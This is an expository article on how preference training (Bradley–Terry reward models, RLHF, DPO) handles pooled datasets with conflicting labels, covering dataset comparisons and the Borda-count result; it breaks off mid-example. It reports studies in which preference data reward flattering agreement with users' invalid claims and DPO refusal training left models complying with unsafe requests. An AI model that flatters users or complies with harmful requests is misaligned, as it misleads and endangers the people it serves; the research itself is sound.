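# What a language model learns to endorse when its pooled preference data encode conflicting values

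## Preference training, pooled data and what "endorse" means

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In a later stage, called preference training, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training makes answers like that one more likely. This stage strongly influences when a chatbot refuses, how long its answers are, what tone it uses and whether it takes a position on contested questions.

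Developers usually merge comparisons from several collections, which different people labelled for different purposes and under different instructions. Those people did not all want the same thing, so a single model is trained on labels that conflict. Knowing exactly what training does with a label helps explain which values the model learns to endorse.

### From a label to a trained model

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a preference pair with the question of whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One answer is yes, because it is meat in a split roll. The other is that it depends on individual beliefs. An annotator picks one, and the resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The annotator's reason and the strength of the preference are usually lost. Some projects collect graded judgments (an early version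 of Claude used an eight-point scale), but according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on post-training, almost everyone reduces these to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Most methods turn such picks into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

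P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights so that the labels they hold become as probable as possible. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, that means minimising the logistic loss:

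−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A pair in the right order with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while the same gap in the wrong order adds 2.13, so training mostly corrects the pairs the model gets wrong. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss is smallest at a compromise. If 60% of them choose "it depends" for the hot dog, the best gap for that pair alone is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

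Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model itself, written π, to produce answers with high scores. It maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before preference training. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the answers the model now writes. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as they part. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A small β lets the model move far in pursuit of reward. Notation varies here: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use β for the inverse quantity, so a large β in their survey means a weak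 penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They started from a known fact, that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

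The last term depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Putting the difference into the logistic loss yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times the log ratio. A model trained with DPO therefore has an implicit reward, which anyone with both sets of weights can compute. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one have increased fortyfold. The implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 40, or about 0.37, which corresponds to a preference probability of only 59%.

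With ideal data and perfect optimisation, RLHF and DPO produce the same model, so theorems about one usually have a counterpart for the other.

### Why developers pool datasets

Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract with a labelling vendor at about $500,000, and says much of the data in the early batches is thrown out. He adds that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and the method behind it. Groups that can't afford such a contract use preference data that others have released.

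Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give that reason outright and document the mixture they built. It has ten sources.

| Source | What the pairs contain | Labeller | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Answers from several chatbots to varied prompts | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| UltraInteract | Correct and incorrect reasoning steps | GPT-4 | 161,927 |
| HH-RLHF | Two replies from an early Claude model | Human | 115,396 |
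| SHP | Two comments under a Reddit post | Human (votes) | 93,301 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Answers to coding tasks | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 |
| HelpSteer | Answers with ratings on five attributes | Human | 37,131 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Answers with separate helpfulness and safety labels | Human | 26,874 |
| Capybara | Multi-turn dialogues | GPT-4 | 14,811 |
| OpenOrca | Answers to general instructions | GPT-4 | 6,926 |
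| Argilla-Math | Mathematics answers | GPT-4 | 2,418 |

The sources total about 849,000 pairs. In a plain merge, each source counts in proportion to its size, so UltraFeedback supplies 40% of the labels, and roughly two thirds of all labels come from OpenAI's models. The remaining third is human feedback, some of it Reddit votes.

The other attraction is breadth. Dong and colleagues compared reward models trained on a four-source mixture and on the full ten. Accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 55.0% to 87.8%, and reasoning accuracy rose from 62.4% to 86.4%. The narrower mixture was paired with an older backbone (Llama 2 rather than Llama 3), so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the data. Still, preference data with no safety pairs are poorly suited to teaching safety, and the ten-source mixture became popular. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based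 Reward Learning* (2025) uses eight of the ten sources, with the same pair counts as in that mixture. It lists the 115,396 HH-RLHF pairs as "HH-RLHF-Helpful", which suggests that the mixture included only the half of that dataset labelled for helpfulness.

Newer recipes also pool preference data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, combines the human-labelled HelpSteer3, a subset of votes from the public chatbot-comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that set, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps HelpSteer3 and the LMArena subset and adds more recent human preferences. NVIDIA has changed the reward model, which now writes out its reasoning about two answers before scoring them and is trained with a penalty on the absolute distance between its scores and the labels. When labels conflict, this penalty is smallest at the median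 label, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is minimised elsewhere, so results proved for Bradley–Terry do not automatically apply to these systems. Open recipes such as *Olmo 3* (2025) still use DPO, and *Olmo 3* draws its prompts from several earlier collections, including UltraFeedback.

### Conflict, error and hidden context

Labels in a merged collection can clash in more than one way, and the differences matter for what training does next.

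A direct label conflict is a pair of opposite labels on the same two responses to the same prompt. PKU-SafeRLHF can produce these conflicts by design, because its annotators compare each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for safety. If the fuller answer to a question about picking locks is judged more helpful but less safe, the two labels favor different responses.

Feature conflict is harder to spot, because no single pair has conflicting labels. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF. The two datasets have different prompts and responses, so the conflict appears only when a model generalises from one to the other and has to learn some overall preference about jokes. They cite the mixture of Dong and colleagues, which contains both sources, as an example of the common practice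 of pooling datasets, which may encode contradictory signals.

Opposite labels for a feature don't necessarily mean that anyone disagrees, though. In the Nemotron safety data, refusals are preferred for harmful prompts and rejected for safe ones. This is one consistent policy, because the prompt is enough to distinguish the two cases. The jokes are a similar case if Reddit posts look different enough from chatbot requests.

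Random labelling error occurs when an annotator who prefers "it depends" clicks on the other answer by mistake. More labels correct for this, because mistakes in both directions average out and reveal the underlying preference. When annotators really disagree, more labels only measure the split more precisely. But the loss function treats error and disagreement alike. A 60–40 division on the hot-dog pair may come from two settled camps or from one population that finds the question close, and the best-fitting gap is 0.41 in both cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual reading of such data treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

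Cleaning the data does not solve this problem. Dong and colleagues deleted about 10% of their data, including pairs with visibly wrong labels and pairs with nearly equal scores. For Reddit, they kept a pair only if one comment had more than twice the score of the other. That rule discards pairs with closer scores, whether the scores were close because readers were careless or because they disagreed.

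*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brings most of this under the idea of hidden context, which is any information that affects the labels but does not reach the model that learns from them. Formally, the value of a response a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and the training data reflect only the average of the resulting choices over z. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for poorer students. Income determines the label, but the reward model never receives it, and the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

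Here z is a fact about the annotator, but it can also be the instruction the annotator was given. In one part of HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful reply, and in another they chose the more harmless one. A developer who merges the two parts without marking them hides the instruction, just as income is hidden in the earlier case. Siththaranjan and colleagues also treat random error as a z that changes with every judgment. This is mathematically convenient, but it blurs the distinction between error and real disagreement, which matters to anyone deciding whether a minority's labels should count.

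Even if a Bradley–Terry model holds for each person, no single one can generally represent the pooled data once context is hidden, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose, for example, that half the annotators score three answers 6, 3 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The pooled data then favour the top answer over the middle one 73% of the time, the middle over the bottom 73%, and the top over the bottom 75%. Scores that fit the first two figures would put the third at 88%, so no scores fit all three. Minimising the loss produces a compromise that matches the Borda count, an old voting rule.

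### Three senses of "endorse"

Saying that a model endorses a value after training can mean at least three different things, and one can be true without the others.

A model endorses a value *by score* if its reward, explicit or implicit, ranks the response expressing that value above the alternative. It endorses the value *by output* if it produces such responses more often than the alternative in use. It endorses the value *by statement* if it affirms the value when asked. The voting results are about scores. Refusal rates and answer lengths measure output, while political questionnaires mostly collect statements. A finding about one kind of endorsement is evidence about the others only where someone has tested whether they are linked.

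DPO's implicit reward can rank two responses differently from the model's output probabilities, because the reward measures how far training has moved a response's probability from the reference model's, while users see responses sampled from the trained model. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request with probability 0.001 and gives one particular compliant answer with probability 0.1. Training raises the probability of the refusal to 0.01 and leaves that of the compliant answer unchanged. The refusal now has a clearly higher implicit reward, but the model is still ten times as likely to give the compliant answer.

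*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often open chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, gave the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. On one validation set the figure was 40 to 42%, where perfect training would typically have reached 93% or more. Part of the shortfall is an artefact of length, because longer answers have lower probabilities and annotators tend to pick them. Adjusting for length raises the figure to 53 or 54%, barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to the fact that DPO seldom reverses an order that the reference model already had wrong.

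Training can even have the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes using DPO only to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from refusing 74.4% of the training prompts to refusing 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals. DPO reduces its loss by widening the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, which can happen while both responses become less likely. The lost probability went to other responses, many of which complied with the unsafe requests.

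Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is weak evidence about behaviour. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that such tests count pairs of responses the model might never write, and that their results correlate only weakly with how often the model's own answers win comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy and win rate were more closely linked early in training, while the model was near its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once it had drifted further away.

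A model's stated values can also differ from the ones it acts on. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they chose, using a dataset of 14,784 value-informed actions across cultures and social topics, and found poor agreement. Some of that gap may come from how the questions are asked. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "equal" or "it depends" to abstract questions about values, their stated rankings matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. When the scenarios also allowed those answers, the correlation fell to zero or below because many models chose them.

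The same problem arises with political stance. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) finds that models often take one position on a politician's post in a multiple-choice format and seem to take another when they reply freely. Some of the free replies addressed a side issue instead, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter design in which choices had consequences, because the twenty models had to carry out the tasks they picked.

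## Where widely used preference datasets disagree

Public preference datasets leave out the annotators' reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the datasets conflict, or over what. A researcher who chooses in advance which features to count, such as jokes or apologies, will miss any she didn't think of. Movva and colleagues instead extract the features from the data. They applied their method to seven datasets: votes from LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), HH-RLHF, Reddit comments from the SHP collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference mixture behind the open model Tulu 3, and two collections of conversations about values, PRISM and Community Alignment.

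### From two responses to a list of preferences

Movva and colleagues first convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers (here 1,536 each) that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtract one list from the other. The result captures how the responses differ, but no reader could interpret it.

A sparse autoencoder turns the difference between two responses into readable features. It is a small network that reconstructs its input from a short list of features, leaving most of them at zero. Each dataset has its own autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A feature is positive when response A shows more of the quality it represents, negative when response B does, and zero when the two don't differ on it. The preference labels are not used up to this point.

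Movva and colleagues then named each feature by showing GPT-5 five pairs with large values of that feature and asking what distinguished the responses. They repeated this with different examples and kept the best description. To check it, they had a smaller model read 300 new pairs and pick the response in each that fitted the description better. They dropped the feature if those picks did not correlate significantly with the autoencoder's values.

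Only then do the labels come in. For each feature z, a logistic regression predicts the annotator's pick:

P(A preferred) = σ( a + b·z + c·ℓ )

Here ℓ is the difference in word count. Annotators often favour longer answers, so without this term they would seem to prefer any feature that tends to accompany length for its own sake. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate at equal length. If A wins 60% of the time when it shows more of the feature and 40% of the time when B does, the change is +20 points.

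They first removed non-English prompts and prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, so the findings concern the subjective English prompts in these datasets.

A reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B provides a benchmark for how well a few readable features predict preferences. The measure is AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response B won, so guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Across five datasets, the features recovered on average 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, but the share ranged from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF.

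Two other checks are reassuring. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A model classified 60.4% of them as mentioning at least one of the pair's four active features, against 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Movva and colleagues also reran the procedure on HH-RLHF with a different random seed and a different embedding model, and got similar features both times.

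### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable* preferences, the ways the two responses differ, from *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict the label. Measurable preferences depend on how the developers generated the responses, not on the annotators.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values, but generated the responses differently. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models at high temperature, a setting that makes output more random. They differ in style, in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four responses with diverse values. These are similar in style, but one may recommend luxury and another thrift. A PRISM annotator may feel strongly about thrift, but her choices can't show it if both responses take the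 same position on it.

| Dataset | Compared responses | Who chose | Strong effect in favour | Strong effect against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Usually from two different models | Users of an open website | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Reddit | Comments by people under a post | Reddit voters | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
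| HH-RLHF | From several early Anthropic research models | Crowdworkers | Neutral, non-profane tone (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | From 21 models | Recruited annotators | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Four from one model | Annotators in five countries | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

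The effects are changes in win rate, in percentage points, for features from each dataset's own list.

When preference datasets are merged, each one influences the pooled preference on a question only through pairs whose responses differ on it. The refusal feature is active in about 16% of Arena's pairs, and each of those pairs adds a label on refusal. A dataset whose responses never refuse adds none, whatever its annotators think about refusal. An apparent consensus in the pool may therefore reflect a single dataset, and a small dataset can dominate a question if responses in the larger ones never differ on it.

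### Features that change sign

Because each autoencoder learns its own features, the lists for different datasets are not directly comparable. Movva and colleagues therefore chose twelve features general enough to appear in several datasets. They used GPT-5-mini to judge which response showed each feature more in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then ran the same regression as before. They left out any combination of dataset and feature where fewer than 5% of pairs showed the feature.

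Several features make a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and in Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment. Arena voters strongly favour an informal tone, but informality hurts in PRISM, where it has the largest effect of all the features tested.

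Movva and colleagues find that the datasets split consistently, with Reddit and Arena on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. This may be because people on Reddit and Arena vote for whatever they enjoy, whereas the other three projects recruited annotators and gave them instructions. But direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting tend to win across the datasets, so merging the data reinforces those two preferences.

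The most consequential conflict is over refusal. It is not among the twelve shared features, so the evidence comes from the datasets' separate lists. A response loses 31 points for refusing in Arena, but it loses 14 points for complying with a harmful request in HH-RLHF and 34 in PKU-SafeRLHF. These are not exact opposites, because Arena's feature covers refusals in general. But the conflict looks real, because when Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the highest values for that feature, they found correct refusals of toxic requests losing to unsafe answers.

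### Strength and relevance

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, work from a list of traits they chose beforehand, such as being more polite or more confident. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash picks the response that shows the trait more, or answers "both" or "neither". The *relevance* of a trait is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one response. Its *strength* is relevance multiplied by Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, here between the judge's picks and the human ones. If p is the share of relevant pairs in which the two agree, and chance agreement is one half, then

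strength = (2p − 1) × relevance

A strength of 0.17 can therefore reflect either a weak preference across all pairs or a strong preference across a minority of them. The trait may distinguish every pair and match the human choice 58.5% of the time, or distinguish a fifth of the pairs and match the human choice in 92.5% of those.

On 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, the largest strengths were for structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Refusing scored only −0.05, which is compatible with the 31-point penalty that Movva and colleagues found. Their change in win rate is essentially the 2p − 1 in the formula, before weighting by relevance, and multiplying −0.31 by the 16% of pairs in which their refusal feature is active gives −0.05. The match is partly luck, since the two teams used different samples and only Movva and colleagues adjusted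 for length. Strength is the better guide to how much a trait shapes the labels overall, while the unweighted figure better shows what happens when one of the two responses is a refusal.

Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's annotators shared Arena's preferences for verbosity, confidence and factual correctness, but favoured more polite and less casual language. Movva and colleagues found the same difference in tone using a different judge and a different method of choosing features, which makes it one of the better-supported differences between these datasets.

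### Agreeing with the user

Developers also worry about agreeableness, because a model that learns to please its users may confirm their mistakes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared this trait across three of the datasets. They kept only conversations in which the user makes a claim and had Gemini 3 Flash grade each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). In a separate check, their grading method matched the majority of three human labels on 275 of 299 examples.

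| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, excludes ties. By this measure, annotators in HH-RLHF and Arena chose the more agreeable response equally often, so the two-point difference between their gaps comes entirely from how often the responses differed. Community Alignment has many more ties, perhaps because a single model wrote all four candidates, but its annotators were also close to indifferent when the responses did differ.

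On this trait, HH-RLHF has the same preference direction as Arena, which doesn't fit the grouping that Movva and colleagues describe. Which datasets agree depends on the trait, so they don't divide into two consistent groups.

The gaps also depend on what the user claims. For correct factual claims, where agreement is the right response, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gaps were +3.4, +23.4 and −2.3, in the same order. Arena's voters rewarded validation most where Bhattacharjee and colleagues think a model should push back, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

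Much of this agreement is harmless. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement that the context did not warrant, the gaps fell to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that annotators do not generally prefer flattery. They also warn that when a dataset is full of correct claims, annotators may favor agreement for good reasons, yet a model may still learn from their labels that agreement is rewarded. The study did not train a model on the labels, so this warning remains a hypothesis.

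### Conflict inside a single dataset

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, measure conflict by training on the data. Their metric, Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC), applies to a dataset that comes divided into n objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF. They train a reward model on the whole dataset and record its accuracy u(s) on each objective s. Then they make one copy per objective, train copy i further on objective i alone, and record the new accuracies u(i, s). Gains are ignored, and losses on the other objectives count by their square:

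ADC = average over i of [ Σ over s ≠ i of min(0, u(i, s) − u(s))² / (n − 1) ]

HH-RLHF scores 85.0 and UltraFeedback 67.2. If accuracy is in percentage points, the typical loss is the square root of each score, or about 9 and 8 points. So a reward model that specialises in one half of HH-RLHF gets noticeably worse at the other. Wu and colleagues also tested how often the HH-RLHF reward model scored a harmful "jailbreak" response above a safe one. The rate began at 46.2%, rose by 6.2 points after extra training on helpfulness and fell by 22.5 points after extra training on harmlessness.

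Hummer, a dataset introduced alongside the Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC) metric, scores 14.4, or 11.0 with a sampling scheme that balances the objectives. It consists of UltraFeedback's pairs, which GPT-4 sorted into six objectives: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 had first refined these objectives to conflict as little as possible. Part of the low score comes from leaving out harmlessness, a well-known source of conflict. ADC probably also picks up ordinary forgetting, because a network trained further on one task often gets worse at others even when the tasks are compatible. It can rank datasets roughly, but it does not isolate disagreement about values.

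ADC also differs in scope from the sign-flip test. Wu and colleagues use it to compare objectives within a dataset, so a low score would not show that the dataset is safe to merge with another. The definition would work just as well for comparing the sources of a pooled dataset, which is the comparison a developer merging datasets needs.

### Opposed values or different contexts

As the jokes illustrate, people can favor a feature in one dataset and disfavor it in another without disagreeing about its value. The datasets differ in their prompts, candidate responses and instructions as well as their annotators, and the cross-dataset test changes all of these at once.

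Community Alignment's 34-point penalty for sustainability probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice, although it can look like hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found responses that brought up sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice on renting and thrift shopping. Another wanted help building a first website and read about hosting powered by renewable energy. The annotators' politics also make hostility a less likely explanation, since 75% place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

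The features ignore the prompt because the method embeds only the responses. To test how much this matters, Movva and colleagues predicted labels directly from the embeddings, then added terms for how prompt and response interact. Average AUC rose only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.726. On HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which suggests that context matters more there. That would make sense, since whether a refusal in that dataset is right can depend on the prompt.

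Using models as judges adds another source of error. Across all features, the average correlation between the autoencoder's values and the judge's reading of the description was only 0.33. Some descriptions are too vague. On Reddit, one feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raises the win rate by 29 points, while another, described as detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations, lowers it by 10. The cross-dataset test avoids part of this problem because the judge applies the same description to every dataset, but the judge may still interpret that description differently for a Reddit comment and a chatbot's reply.

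Some of these doubts matter less for predicting what a model will learn than for deciding what to do about a conflict. A reward model learns correlations, so it can learn to give sustainability lower scores whatever the annotators meant, and relabelling Arena's refusals does change the reward model trained on them. But if preferences conflict because the contexts differ, the developer can try to make the context visible to the model. If people want different things in the same situation, someone has to choose between them or serve them separately.

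Having different annotators label the same pairs is the cleanest way to separate the effect of context from that of the annotators. MultiPref, which Findeis and colleagues also analysed, comes close to this. It has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. Even on the traits where these groups differed most, they leaned the same way and differed only in strength. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert labels, 0.37 in both non-expert samples and 0.38 for GPT-4. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI annotators may follow simpler rules. The same trait scored 0.16 in Arena, so switching datasets changed the result more than switching annotators did. This favours context as an explanation, but strength also depends on how often responses differ in length, and none of these groups consists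 of Reddit or Arena voters. Group averages can also hide opposing preferences among individuals.

Community Alignment provides the best evidence here on disagreement between individuals because it records who made each choice. Movva and colleagues fitted a version of their regression in which every annotator has a personal weight for each feature, drawn from a bell curve around the group's average. The spread of that curve shows how subjective the feature is. The choice between paragraphs and lists divides people by far the most. Movva and colleagues note that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) had already found response style divisive in other datasets. The next most divisive features are practical suggestions with no ethical or political reframing, sustainability, and cultural or spiritual reflection.

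Annotators again differ mostly in degree. The average weight on sustainability is −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators, so under the bell-curve assumption only about one annotator in ten favours it. The average describes the other nine fairly well but has the wrong sign for the tenth.

Some of the differences are linked to annotators' backgrounds. Their weights on sustainability vary significantly with politics and country, and their weights on cultural or spiritual reflection with politics and education. Country also predicts how annotators respond to advice that favours traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority. In these cases the hidden context is a fact about the annotator, and it cannot be recovered from a dataset that drops annotator identities before release.

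## How one reward score turns conflicting labels into a vote

Developers who merge preference datasets rarely decide whose labels should prevail when they conflict, so the training loss determines the outcome. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that such losses amount to voting rules, even when their designers meant to take no position on how to combine people's preferences. The exact rule is known for the Bradley–Terry loss, and it has some well-documented oddities.

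### Two responses

Take one prompt with two possible responses, and suppose that a share p of all labels favours the first. The loss is smallest when the reward model predicts that preference with probability p, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) note in a proof in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. As with the hot-dog pair, the best gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled label share:

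r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) )

The response with more than half of the labels gets the higher score. Who gave the labels, and under what instruction, makes no difference.

Now let the labels come from two datasets. In dataset A, 90% of labels favour refusing a borderline request over answering it, and in dataset B only 30% do. If A supplies a share w of the labels, the pooled share for refusal is

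p = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

Refusal therefore scores higher once A supplies more than a third of the labels. With equal numbers of labels from each dataset, refusal leads by 0.41. If B's labels outnumber A's three to one, answering leads by 0.20, although no annotator has changed their mind.

A can win with a minority of the labels because its annotators are more united. Their support for refusal is 40 points above an even split, while support among B's annotators is 20 points below it. Pooling the labels gives a different result from averaging the scores that each dataset would produce alone. A reward model trained only on A scores refusal 2.20 higher than answering, and one trained only on B scores answering 0.85 higher than refusal. If developers averaged those gaps in proportion to the number of labels, refusal would win once A supplied about 28% of the labels, rather than 33%.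 The difference is small here, but it is one sign that a vote can depart from average utility.

The share w counts only labels on pairs that contrast the two behaviours. Suppose A has 20,000 pairs, half of which compare a refusal with an answer, and B has 100,000 pairs, of which 16% do. A makes up only 17% of the merged data but supplies 38% of the labels that count towards w, so refusal wins. A developer who checks only the sizes of the datasets would predict that answering wins.

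Merged datasets seldom label the same pair. The formula still roughly applies when the reward model treats pairs from the two datasets as alike, because it must fit one reward gap to both sets of labels. If the prompts distinguish the two datasets' pairs, the model can learn a separate gap for each dataset.

### Three or more responses

With more than two responses, the best gap for one pair may be incompatible with the best gaps for the others, so the fitted scores are a compromise. They rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century.

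In an election with n candidates, each voter gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to their second and so on down to zero. A candidate's points from one voter are the number of rivals that the voter ranks lower. The version for preference data replaces this count with an average. Fix a prompt, let D be the candidate distribution from which the compared responses come, and write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Then

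Borda(y) = average over z drawn from D of P(y ≻ z)

The theorem assumes unlimited labels on pairs of responses drawn independently from D, and a reward model that can give every response any score. If the loss also has a finite minimum, Bradley–Terry learning scores one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The loss for the prompt is

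−average over y and z drawn from D of P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Its derivative with respect to the score r(y) is

D(y) · average over z of [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z) ]

At the minimum, this must be zero for every response that D can produce, which gives

Borda(y) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

So the fitted scores reproduce each response's overall win rate, even where their predictions for individual match-ups are wrong. The average over z of σ(t − r(z)) is a function f(t) that is the same for every response and increases with t, because each term does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), a higher Borda score means a higher reward and vice versa. The proof does not require annotators to follow a Bradley–Terry model, so it also covers pooled data that no Bradley–Terry model fits.

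Halpern and colleagues trace the equation at the centre of the proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. In a round-robin tournament, the equation implies that the fitted strengths rank players by how many games they won. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. These authors all assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. A 2009 paper by Anderson and three co-authors, on Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking, comes closest to the modern statement.

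Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2023. They defined P(y ≻ z) as an average over whatever hidden context influenced the labels, so the theorem applies both to annotators with different values and to datasets with different instructions. They also tested it on a simulated problem in which each response is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response is worth a to everyone. At 0.8 or above, it is worth 2a to half the annotators and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still a. The response 0.9 has a higher average value than 0.7, but a lower Borda score (0.50 versus 0.80). The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the averages.

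Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DPO's implicit reward also ranks responses by Borda score. Training therefore multiplies the probability of the responses with the highest Borda scores by the largest factor. Halpern and colleagues derive the same relation for RLHF. In both cases, the vote determines which responses the model scores highest, but not necessarily which ones it produces most often.

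Real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Labels are limited, and a network can't score each response independently of the others. This restriction can make the reward model rank two responses in the wrong order even when every labeler agrees on which is better. The theorem describes the scores that minimize the loss under ideal conditions, and a particular reward model may not learn them.

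### A majority's first choice can lose

Suppose five annotators compare three responses to a question about a risky hobby: a full answer, a cautious answer that leaves out some details, and a refusal. Three rank the full answer first, the cautious answer second and the refusal last. The other two rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. Each annotator compares every pair once.

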